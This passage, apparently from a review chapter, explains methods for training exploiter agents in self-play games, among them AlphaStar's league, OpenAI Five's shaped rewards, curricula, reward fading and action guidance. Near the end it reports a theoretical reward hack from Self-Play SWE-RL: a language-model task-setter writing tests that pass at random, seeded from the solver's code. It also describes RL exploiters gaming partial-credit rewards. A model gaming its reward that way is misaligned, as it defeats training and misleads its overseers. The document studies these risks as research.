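Vinyals and colleagues deal with this by changing the opponent. If a main exploiter's chance of beating the current main agent is below 20%, it plays half its games against saved versions of the main agents. Otherwise it plays only current main agents. It chooses each saved version with probability proportional to x(1 − x), where x is its win rate against that version. If draws are ignored, x(1 − x) is the variance of a win-or-lose reward, and this variance also scales the learner's update.

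Suppose an exploiter wins 1% of its games against the current main agent and does better against five older versions. The last column shows a weighting of 1 − x, which favours the hardest opponents.

| Saved version | Exploiter's win rate | x(1 − x) | Share of games | Share if weighted by 1 − x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 2% | 0.02 | 3% | 31% |
| Second newest | 10% | 0.09 | 14% | 28% |
| Middle | 30% | 0.21 | 32% | 22% |
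| Second oldest | 50% | 0.25 | 38% | 16% |
| Oldest | 90% | 0.09 | 14% | 3% |

The exploiter wins about 42% of its games against saved versions with x(1 − x), and would win about 21% with 1 − x. Main agents normally use a power of 1 − x, because they need to remove every weakness and they gain little from opponents they always beat. A struggling main agent switches to x(1 − x).

The rule doesn't lower the standard for earning a reward. A forgiving reward would give the exploiter credit for a weak result against a strong opponent, whereas the league rewards it for a full win against a weaker one. The exploiter may then learn an exploit that works only on an old version. This risk is limited because it plays at least half its games against the current main agent and returns to current opponents when its win rate against them reaches 20%. At that win rate, the variance is 0.16, already nearly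 two thirds of its maximum.

A main exploiter joins the league when it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or when it reaches the time limit of about 4 billion steps, roughly a day of training. A league exploiter joins when it reaches the same win rate against every player in the league, or after about 2 billion steps, and then has a 25% chance of starting again from the imitation network. The time limits therefore admit exploiters that fail to meet the strict 70% threshold. This probably does little harm, because main agents rarely play opponents they almost always beat.

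In smaller experiments with one race and one map, a league of main agents alone produced a main agent rated 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. On the scale that Vinyals and colleagues use, the agent rated 1,824 would be expected to beat the one rated 1,540 in about three games out of four. The exploiters were often easy to exploit. The full league contained about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents.

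### Rewards for following human strategies

Main agents also earn rewards for copying human strategies. Before a game, the training program may pick a human recording and give the agent a summary of it. The summary lists the first 20 buildings and units in order, and everything the player built or researched during the game. The agent earns more when its play is closer to this summary. Each kind of extra reward is active a quarter of the time.

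Vinyals and colleagues give an example of the problem these rewards address. An agent that fights well with ground units will do worse when it first tries air units, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. A reward for winning therefore discourages the attempt, and the agent is very unlikely to find a skilled air attack by chance.

The extra rewards measure imitation, so an agent could earn them while losing. The design limits this problem by giving the agent a strategy to follow in some games and none in others. AlphaStar had no strategy to copy when it played people online.

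Another small experiment estimated how much each use of human data contributed. Without human data, the agent's rating was 149. Starting from the imitation network raised it to 1,020, only 84 points above that network's rating before reinforcement learning. Adding a penalty for straying from the network raised the rating to 1,400, and then adding the strategies with their rewards raised it to 1,540. In this order, the penalty added more than the strategies and their rewards did.

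### When exploiters stop winning

AlphaStar's main exploiters won less often as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust, and they also report that the main agents improved against a separate set of 17 strategies. But the exploiters' win rate would also fall if the exploiters had stalled, and later work suggests that this was at least part of the explanation.

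In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) at the Chinese company Tencent tried to repeat the method with far less computing power. They trained agents for one race on one map, and their system generated games at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed. In several runs that copied AlphaStar's league, the main agent settled within a few days on one of two early attacks. Training each exploiter for as many steps as in AlphaStar would have taken more than ten days. With fewer steps, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, and they fell further behind as it improved.

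Han and colleagues made the exploiters stronger at the start. They trained six extra imitation networks, each on human games that featured a particular unit or tactic. They also let a new exploiter continue from a past one that still won 20–50% of its games against the main agent, choosing the one closest to 50%. This uses the same principle as AlphaStar's rule, but raises the success rate by improving the exploiter instead of weakening its opponent. Always continuing from the strongest past exploiter worked less well in their trials. When the training periods were too short, the league filled with strong exploiters that played alike, which disrupted the main agent's learning.

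In week-long comparisons, the new exploiters used a much wider range of units, and the main agent became stronger than the one in the copied league, but the league as a whole was only slightly better. A penalty that kept each agent close to its version from about half a day earlier brought a larger improvement. After 57 days with these and other changes, the main agents won 35 of 36 games against four players from the top two human ranks. The copied league did not train for 57 days, so it might have recovered with more time. Han and colleagues' imitation network was also much weaker than AlphaStar's, which put the copied league at a disadvantage.

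### Exploiters with a goal

In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), Huang, Wu and colleagues, another Tencent team, gave exploiters particular strategies to try. They collected 193 strategies from human games and tracked how well the main agent played each. About 30% of exploiters started as copies of the main agent and refined one of its most successful strategies. Half started from the imitation network and learned a strategy the main agent played badly. The rest had no assigned strategy, as in AlphaStar. Exploiters with a strategy kept it until their next reset, which gave them time to become good at it.

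AlphaStar's reward for copying a build order gives partial credit for overall similarity. Huang and colleagues found that exploiters learning unfamiliar strategies collected this credit by building the common units and skipping the crucial ones. If a plan has 20 items and depends on the fifth, an agent that builds the other 19 still gets nearly full credit.

The replacement reward gives credit for each correct item only until the first mistake, so this agent would get credit for four items out of 20. It is stricter about order but still rewards partial progress. A separate training term pushes the agent towards the item it missed. For each of the six difficult strategies tested, an agent that had built all the earlier items correctly went on to build the last one 0% of the time with the old reward and between 50% and 80% of the time with the new method. These figures combine the effects of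 the reward and the extra training term.

Huang and colleagues also trained their own copy of AlphaStar's league for ten days with the same computing power. The copy's exploiters gradually stopped beating its main agent. The new league kept producing exploiters that were evenly matched with its main agent, even though that agent was stronger than the copy's. The new league's exploiters scored 0.229 on a measure of how varied their strategies were, compared with 0.002 for the copy's.

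The main agents then played every saved agent from both leagues. The copied league's main agent won 70.2% of its games on average but only 1% against its toughest opponent. The new league's main agent won 84.1% on average and 44% against its toughest opponent. This is strong evidence that the copied league left a serious weakness uncorrected.

This is weaker evidence about the exploiters' goals, because the new agents also had a network for predicting the opponent's strategy and a reward for scouting. In five-day runs without these additions, exploiters with chosen goals produced a better main agent than exploiters with randomly picked strategies, so the choice of goal seems to matter.

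The finished agent played 20 games against each of three professionals and won 32 of the 60. Its win rate fell as they studied it. AlphaStar's online games were anonymous and did not test this kind of repeated play. Huang and colleagues note that strong players had beaten AlphaStar easily with an early attack called a cannon rush. AlphaStar's 17 test strategies had included one, so improving against a trained agent's version of an attack didn't guarantee that AlphaStar could withstand the same attack from people.

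### OpenAI Five's hand-designed reward

OpenAI Five did without exploiters and used a dense reward. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base in games of about 45 minutes, which gave the program around 20,000 decisions per game. As OpenAI (2018) describes it, the reward consisted mostly of statistics that human players watch:

- the hero's net worth
- kills, deaths and assists (helping a teammate make a kill)
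- last hits, the killing blows on computer-controlled units that earn a player gold

Both teams could earn most of these rewards by gathering gold and leaving each other alone. OpenAI prevented this by subtracting the other team's average reward from each hero's reward. If one hero earns 5 for a kill and nobody else earns anything, each of the five opponents receives −1, so the rewards across both teams sum to zero. Guo and colleagues later used a similar subtraction for their StarCraft II exploiter.

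Another setting, "team spirit", mixed each hero's reward with the team's average. If one hero earns 5 points and its four teammates earn none, the hero keeps all 5 at a setting of 0. At 0.5 it gets 3 and each teammate gets 0.5, and at 1 all five get 1. OpenAI raised the setting from 0 to 1 during training so that heroes could learn the effects of their own actions before sharing rewards.

Discounting made rewards during the game more important. At the longest horizon OpenAI used in the 2018 version, a reward five minutes away counted for half its value, so at the start of a typical game, a win at the end counted for about 0.25% of its full value.

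OpenAI tested a reward based only on winning and losing, using an earlier program that played one against one. Training was about ten times slower and partly stalled midway. The program reached a skill rating of 70, about the level of a semi-professional, while the best program with the shaped reward reached 90. This was one experiment on a simpler game, and it changed both when the reward was given and what it measured, but success still meant winning. It shows that a win-only reward could work well in 2018, despite the slower training and lower rating.

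Berner and colleagues likewise considered the extra rewards important for the full game. They wrote these rewards at the start, using their own knowledge of Dota 2, and changed them only slightly. One version had a bug that heavily penalized reaching level 25, but the agent trained with it still beat amateur teams. A designer who looks only at results can therefore miss a serious error in a hand-designed reward.

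To look for weaknesses, OpenAI let the public play the finished program for four days. The program lost 42 of 7,257 games, to 29 of the 3,193 teams that played. People abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, but it won 99% of the games that weren't abandoned. Some teams beat it more than once, so they may have found a weakness they could exploit repeatedly.

### Whether self-play makes leagues unnecessary

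OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against itself and 20% against its past versions. The 2026 Generals.io agent became superhuman by playing only its current self. Superhuman play in some complex games therefore doesn't require a league.

In AlphaStar's smaller experiments, self-play alone produced a high rating of 1,519, almost the same as the 1,540 for a mixture of self-play and games against past versions. But the self-play agent's win rate against the past version it found hardest to beat averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture. It was forgetting how to beat strategies it had once mastered, which its rating barely reflected.

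The Generals.io results are some evidence of robustness, since two expert players had two months to find a weakness in a fixed agent, but a trained exploiter can search much harder. KataGo also became superhuman through self-play, yet exploiters found ways to beat it. Whether a league is needed probably also depends on the game. An agent trained by self-play has more to forget in StarCraft II, where many strategies beat each other in cycles, than in a game where the stronger strategy nearly always wins.

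A designer can use AlphaStar's opponent-selection rule to train an exploiter without a whole league, as long as they have saved versions of the opponent from different stages of its training. A designer who has only the finished opponent must raise the exploiter's success rate another way, such as with a better starting strategy or a reward after every move like the Minimax Exploiter's.

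## Methods for setting and adjusting strictness during training

A designer may eventually want to hold an exploiter to a strict standard, but a new exploiter may almost never beat a fully trained opponent. The designer can either make early wins easier without changing the reward, or start with a more forgiving reward and tighten it as the exploiter improves.

### Easier tasks under the same reward

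The 2026 Generals.io agent earned the same reward for a win throughout its training, but its early games were much easier to win. On a full-sized map, the two generals start at least 17 steps apart. Straka and colleagues started training with them 2–6 steps apart, then increased the distance to 4–8, 6–13, 11–17 and finally 17–28 steps. To move to each new range, the agent had to win at least 60% of 512 test games against an opponent that moved at random. The test needs a fixed opponent because win rates in self-play stay near one half at any distance.

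A curriculum is a sequence of tasks that get harder. Straka and colleagues say that training at full distance from the start is not effective, but they report no runs without the curriculum for comparison. Even with the curriculum, learning can start slowly. In one of their experiments, five runs learned from only a quarter of the moves played, and two of them stayed on an early plateau for about 16 and 20 hours.

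*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) introduced the simulated sports in which Gleave and colleagues later trained their exploiters. In one of them, Kick and Defend, the penalty taker never learned to kick if the positions of the ball and the players varied a lot from the start, and it learned to kick from only one spot if they never varied. A curriculum that started with a little variation and gradually added more solved both problems.

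The opponent's strength also sets the difficulty. Bansal and colleagues trained four sumo wrestlers by self-play, each against a different range of its own past versions, then had the four play each other. Among humanoids, the wrestler that met versions from the most recent half of training won 63% of its games, compared with 35% for the one that met every past version equally often and 25% for the one that met only the latest. Among four-legged ants, meeting every past version worked best. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained ant is still a useful opponent in a small ring, whereas an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps. Agents therefore learn little from very easy wins, which is also why AlphaStar's exploiters favoured opponents they beat about half the time.

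An exploiter that trains on easier tasks, with the generals starting close together, could also learn tricks that stop working at full distance. If the frozen opponent trained only at normal distances, it may play badly from the closer starts simply because they are unfamiliar. No experiment here measures this risk, but a designer can check for it by testing the exploiter in the normal game after every stage.

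### Fading out the extra reward

Bansal and colleagues' agents had to learn to stand and walk before they could win anything. At each step of a game, an agent's reward was

r = αs + (1 − α)R

where s is a dense reward for basic movement and R is the reward for the result, which is 0 until the game ends. The weight α fell steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 500 rounds of training, or 1,000 in Kick and Defend. The agents typically spent 10–15% of training with some dense reward and the rest with only the result.

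If the dense reward fades too early, the agents cannot yet move well enough to win, so they rarely receive the remaining reward and learning stalls. Bansal and colleagues call the dense reward crucial because without it the agents could not find the reward for winning.

To see what happens if the dense reward never fades, they trained other agents on the sum of both rewards throughout. The sumo wrestlers learned to stand and move to the centre of the ring. The goalkeeper learned to stay on its feet but not to defend, and the penalty taker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. Agents trained with fading clearly beat these agents in tests of 800 games.

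The size of the rewards helps explain the sumo result. A humanoid received 5 for each step it stayed upright and 1,000 for winning. With a discount factor of 0.995, standing indefinitely would be worth about 1,000, ignoring the smaller penalties for effort and for distance from the centre. An immediate win was worth no more than that, and it ended both the match and the rewards for standing. Fading raises the relative value of winning, so that a win is worth 200 steps of standing when α is 0.5 and 1,800 steps when α is 0.1.

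Bansal and colleagues compared fading only with no fading, so their results don't show how long a fade should last. Their comparison also changed both when the reward arrived and what it measured, but not the standard for winning.

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Collective Intelligence from Massive-Agent Cooperation and Competition*, changed the reward in stages instead. In their game, Lux, two teams gather fuel and build cities for 360 turns, and the team with more city tiles at the end wins. The agents trained by self-play in three phases:

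1. They earned rewards during the game for gaining workers, city tiles, research points and fuel.
2. They earned a reward only at the end, equal to the square root of the difference in city tiles, positive for the winner and negative for the loser.
3. They earned 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

Phase 2 changes the timing of the reward from phase 1. Phase 3 keeps the phase 2 timing but makes the reward stricter, because the agent no longer gains anything by losing more narrowly.

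Training too long on either early reward could teach an agent a poor strategy. In phase 1, agents built more city tiles than they could fuel, and whole cities collapsed at night. In phase 2, an agent that won nine games by one tile and lost the tenth by 100 would still average 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1 per game. In phase 3, the same agent would average +0.8.

The final agent won up to 90% of its games against the winning program from a public 2021 Lux competition. The sequence can therefore produce a strong player, but the win rate alone doesn't show how much each phase contributed.

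### Separate agents for separate rewards

Fading gives one agent a reward that changes during training. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *Action Guidance*, instead trained two agents at once in a simple real-time strategy game. A helper learned from a shaped reward, while the main agent learned only from the task's own reward. The method works as follows:

1. At each step, the program lets the helper choose the move with probability 95% and the main agent with probability 5%.
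2. Both agents learn from every game, each using its own reward. The update allows for the fact that the other agent may have chosen the move.
3. After a set period, the helper's share of the moves falls steadily, usually to zero.

The helper leads play towards situations that earn the task's reward, and the main agent learns from those successes without receiving the helper's bonuses.

Huang and Ontañón tested this on three tasks, with ten runs of each method. The agent earned 1 for each attack in the first task and 1 for each combat unit it built in the second. In the third, it played a fixed opponent that moved at random but favoured attacking and gathering resources, and it earned 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The table gives the average reward from the task itself. In the short handover, the helper's share stayed at 95% for 800,000 steps, then fell to zero over 1 million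 steps. In the long one, it stayed at 95% for 2 million steps, then fell to zero over 7 million. In the partial handover, it stopped falling at 50%.

| Training method | Attacking | Building units | Beating the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task's own reward only | 3.30 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Shaped reward only | 10.00 | 9.57 | 0.08 |
| Short handover | 11.00 | 2.95 | −0.06 |
| Short handover, skipping empty batches | 11.00 | 9.48 | −0.05 |
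| Long handover | 11.00 | 8.31 | 0.11 |
| Long handover, skipping empty batches | 11.00 | 6.96 | 0.52 |
| Partial handover | 11.00 | 9.67 | 0.40 |
| Partial handover, skipping empty batches | 10.67 | 9.36 | 0.30 |

Huang and Ontañón tested "skipping empty batches," in which an agent does not update on a batch of play that contains none of its reward. They suspected that too many empty batches made the main agent settle on a strategy too soon. Skipping them helped in some cases and hurt in others, and they call the results inconclusive.

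The length of the handover raises the same problem as the length of a fade. Against the opponent, a short handover did no better than training on the task's own reward, presumably because the main agent had to play alone before it could win. A long handover gave the main agent time to learn but also passed on the helper's habits. In the building task, the helper gathered all the resources before building any combat units, and the main agent copied this after a long handover. After a short handover with skipping, it learned to gather and build at the same time. In one example it had three units by time 890, compared with 1,410 for an agent trained on the shaped reward. The two methods earned almost the same average reward, 9.48 and 9.57, so the averages don't reflect this difference in speed, which would matter against an opponent that attacked early.

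The shaped reward for the third task also gave a bonus more weight than the aim, with 7 for each combat unit and only 5 for winning. In Huang and Ontañón's example, an agent trained on this reward built up a large force but still hadn't won by time 6,000. A main agent trained by action guidance rushed the enemy with its workers and was about to win by time 440.

Action guidance therefore removes the bonuses from the main agent's reward, but the bonuses still influence the games the agent learns from. The opponent was also very weak, and the results varied widely between runs. The experiment shows that the method can work against a frozen opponent, but not how well it would work against a strong one.

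### Grading each game against recent games

A designer can avoid choosing a series of pass marks by grading each game against the learner's own recent results. In *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*, Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2020) did this with a version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning board games by self-play and search. The designer only has to rank the possible results from worst to best. A player whose result is better than a fraction f of those in recent games gets a reward of 2f − 1, which ranges from −1 to about 1.

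In the copying game, for example, a learner could rank each attempt against its recent ones by the number of rounds won, so the standard would rise as the learner improved, without the designer adjusting it. For a random learner, winning five of the ten rounds beats about 79% of recent attempts and earns +0.57. Once the learner wins 70% of rounds, the same result beats only about 5% and earns −0.91.

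If a learner estimates future reward, its old estimates become wrong whenever the standard changes. Schmidt and colleagues' network therefore predicts the result instead of the reward, estimating the chances of a win, draw or loss and the number of moves left. The program uses the current ranking to convert this prediction into a reward.

They tested the method on a small chess-like game with two kings on a board three squares wide and nine long. A player wins by capturing the other king or reaching the far end, and a game with no winner after 180 moves is a draw. Faster wins and slower losses rank higher. The ranking used the 125 most recent games. After every 25 training games, each agent played an 18-game match against a perfect player. The experiment compared four rewards:

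- The plain reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Agents trained on it took a long time to stop making moves that kept a winning position but let the game run out of time. They never learned to delay defeat as long as possible.
- The hand-tuned reward also paid more for faster wins. It led to perfect play quickly, but it used the same formula as the final test, which a designer would not normally know in advance.
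- The rank-based reward started slowly, since the agent played at random until it had results to compare. It then learned quickly.
- The rank-based reward with a bonus added a gap of about 0.5 between the slowest win and the slowest loss. It led to faster learning at first, but the agent then spent some time on a plateau.

The experiment varied how the four rewards graded results, but all four came at the end of the game. It used only one small game, and the agents trained by self-play against opponents of their own strength. Ranking adds nothing when the only results are "win" and "loss", but an exploiter that loses every game to a frozen opponent could still learn from ranking if some losses were better than others.

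Ranking also fails when every recent result is the same, for example when a learner always draws against the copying opponent. Schmidt and colleagues rely on random exploration to keep some variety in the results.

In games of chance, ranking can also favour the wrong strategy, because it ignores the size of a gain. Suppose an exploiter can either win 1 chip every hand or win 50 chips in one hand out of ten and nothing in the rest. The second strategy averages 5 chips a hand, but the first does better in nine hands out of ten, so an exploiter that ranked single hands could settle on the first.

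### Paying a task-setter for middling difficulty

Another approach is to train a second agent to set tasks and reward it when they are neither too easy nor too hard. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to software repair rather than games, with a single language model playing both roles. As the task-setter, the model puts a bug into a real program and supplies tests that reveal the bug. As the solver, it makes several attempts, typically eight, to fix it.

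The solver earns a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The task-setter earns −1 for an invalid bug and −0.8 for one that the solver always or never fixes. For any other bug it earns 1 − 1.8s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that fix it. The task-setter therefore earns about 0.78 for a bug fixed in one of eight attempts and about −0.58 for one fixed in seven of eight.

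The formula seems to favour bugs that are almost impossible, but such bugs often defeat all eight attempts and earn the penalty. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the task-setter's average reward for a valid bug is

1 − 1.8[p + (1 − p)^8]

This is highest at p = 1 − 8^(−1/7), or about 26%. Wei and colleagues put the best rate at around 20%. The peak is broad, since any rate from 17% to 38% yields at least 0.27, compared with 0.37 at the top. The best rate also depends on group size. With 64 attempts, it would fall to about 6%, where the solver's reward has about a quarter of its greatest possible variance. Larger groups would therefore push the task-setter towards tasks that teach the solver more slowly.

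Wei and colleagues' model improved by 10.4 and 7.8 percentage points on two benchmarks and stayed ahead of a model trained on tasks from human developers. The reward for middling difficulty contributed very little, since a task-setter rewarded only for valid bugs did almost as well. Wei and colleagues suggest that the task-setter can learn little from a single noisy number about how to adjust a bug, and that tasks of the wrong difficulty waste effort but do no harm. Continuing to create new bugs mattered more, since a model trained only to repair bugs saved from earlier runs did worse.

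Wei and colleagues also explain how a capable task-setter could earn its full reward while the solver learns little or nothing of general use. It could write a test that passes at random 20% of the time, whatever the solver does. Requiring the test to give the same answer each time wouldn't prevent this, because the test could calculate a pseudo-random number from the text of the solver's code. A task-setter with less freedom could keep using one kind of problem, such as multiplying ever longer numbers, and adjust only the length. These arguments are theoretical, and the experiments did not reveal such behaviour. As precautions, they recommend basing tasks on varied real programs and limiting how far training moves the task-setter from its original instructions.

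A success rate in the right range helps an exploiter learn only if its success depends on how it plays. An opponent rewarded for losing a quarter of its games could resign one game in four at random. The exploiter would get a mix of wins and losses, but its moves would be the same on average in both, so it would have nothing to learn from.

### A procedure for the copying opponent

A designer can combine several of these ideas into a five-step procedure for training a learner against the opponent that copies the learner's previous move. The figures for this opponent are exact calculations, not training results.

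**Measuring the starting success rate.** Before training, the learner plays a few hundred ten-round attempts, and the designer records how many rounds it wins in each. These records give the success rate for every possible pass mark. A shorter test can mislead, because a learner that plays randomly will occasionally win at least 8 rounds but has a 71% chance of never doing so in a hundred attempts.

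Gleave and colleagues found that random and motionless players won as many as 30–50% of games in Kick and Defend but less than 1% in sumo. The same reward for winning can therefore be informative in one game and sparse in another.

One method is to choose a pass mark that the learner sometimes meets and sometimes misses. For a random learner, this is "win at least 4 rounds". A learner that repeats its last move 90% of the time would almost never pass that mark, but it wins at least one round in 40% of attempts, so it should start with "win at least 1". The mathematics of the update and experiments with language models support this method, but nobody seems to have tested it directly on exploiters.

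Designers can see how much the learner is missing by tracking its gain against the best response's, which here is 10 points per attempt. Experiments in Sumo Ants and small poker games support this step, because learners there missed large gains that didn't show in their rewards or win rates. In bigger games, designers have to use the best known exploiter in place of the best response.

**The designer can raise the mark as success becomes common.** The table shows what happens if the designer raises it by one win whenever the success rate reaches 75%. The figures are for a hypothetical learner that starts by playing randomly, gradually wins more rounds, and splits the rest evenly between draws and losses.

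| New pass mark | Share of rounds won when it takes effect | Success rate at that point | Share of the best response's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at least 4 | 33% | 44% | 0% |
| Win at least 5 | 46% | 52% | 19% |
| Win at least 6 | 56% | 52% | 33% |
| Win at least 7 | 65% | 51% | 47% |
| Win at least 8 | 74% | 49% | 61% |
| Win at least 9 | 82% | 45% | 74% |
| Win all 10 | 90% | 36% | 86% |

A designer who kept the first pass mark would see a 75% success rate even though the learner was collecting only 19% of the available gain. Under the last mark, only a strategy that wins every round passes every time, so a weak shortcut cannot earn the full reward.

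The 75% threshold is a judgement. By calculation, "win at least 5" gives a stronger push than "win at least 4" as soon as the learner passes the easier mark 62% of the time. Waiting until 75% makes the designer less likely to raise the mark after a lucky run. Waiting until 95% would weaken the push to little more than a quarter of what "win at least 6" would then give. The Generals.io curriculum and the rank-based reward indirectly support a rising standard, but neither experiment raised a pass mark against a frozen opponent.

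Testing agents on unseen opponents is useful because Bansal and colleagues found that agents trained for a long time against one opponent did well against that kind of play but worse against opponents from other training runs. Training three agents as a pool strengthened the humanoid wrestlers but made little difference to the ant-like ones.

The best response to the copying opponent is also narrow. Against Copybot, which plays the move that beats the learner's last move, it would draw every round after the first because both players would choose the same move. An opponent that expected the pattern could win all of those rounds. This doesn't matter if the designer only wants to beat the copying opponent. If the exploiter has to handle other predictable players too, the designer should include some of them in training and keep others back for the test.
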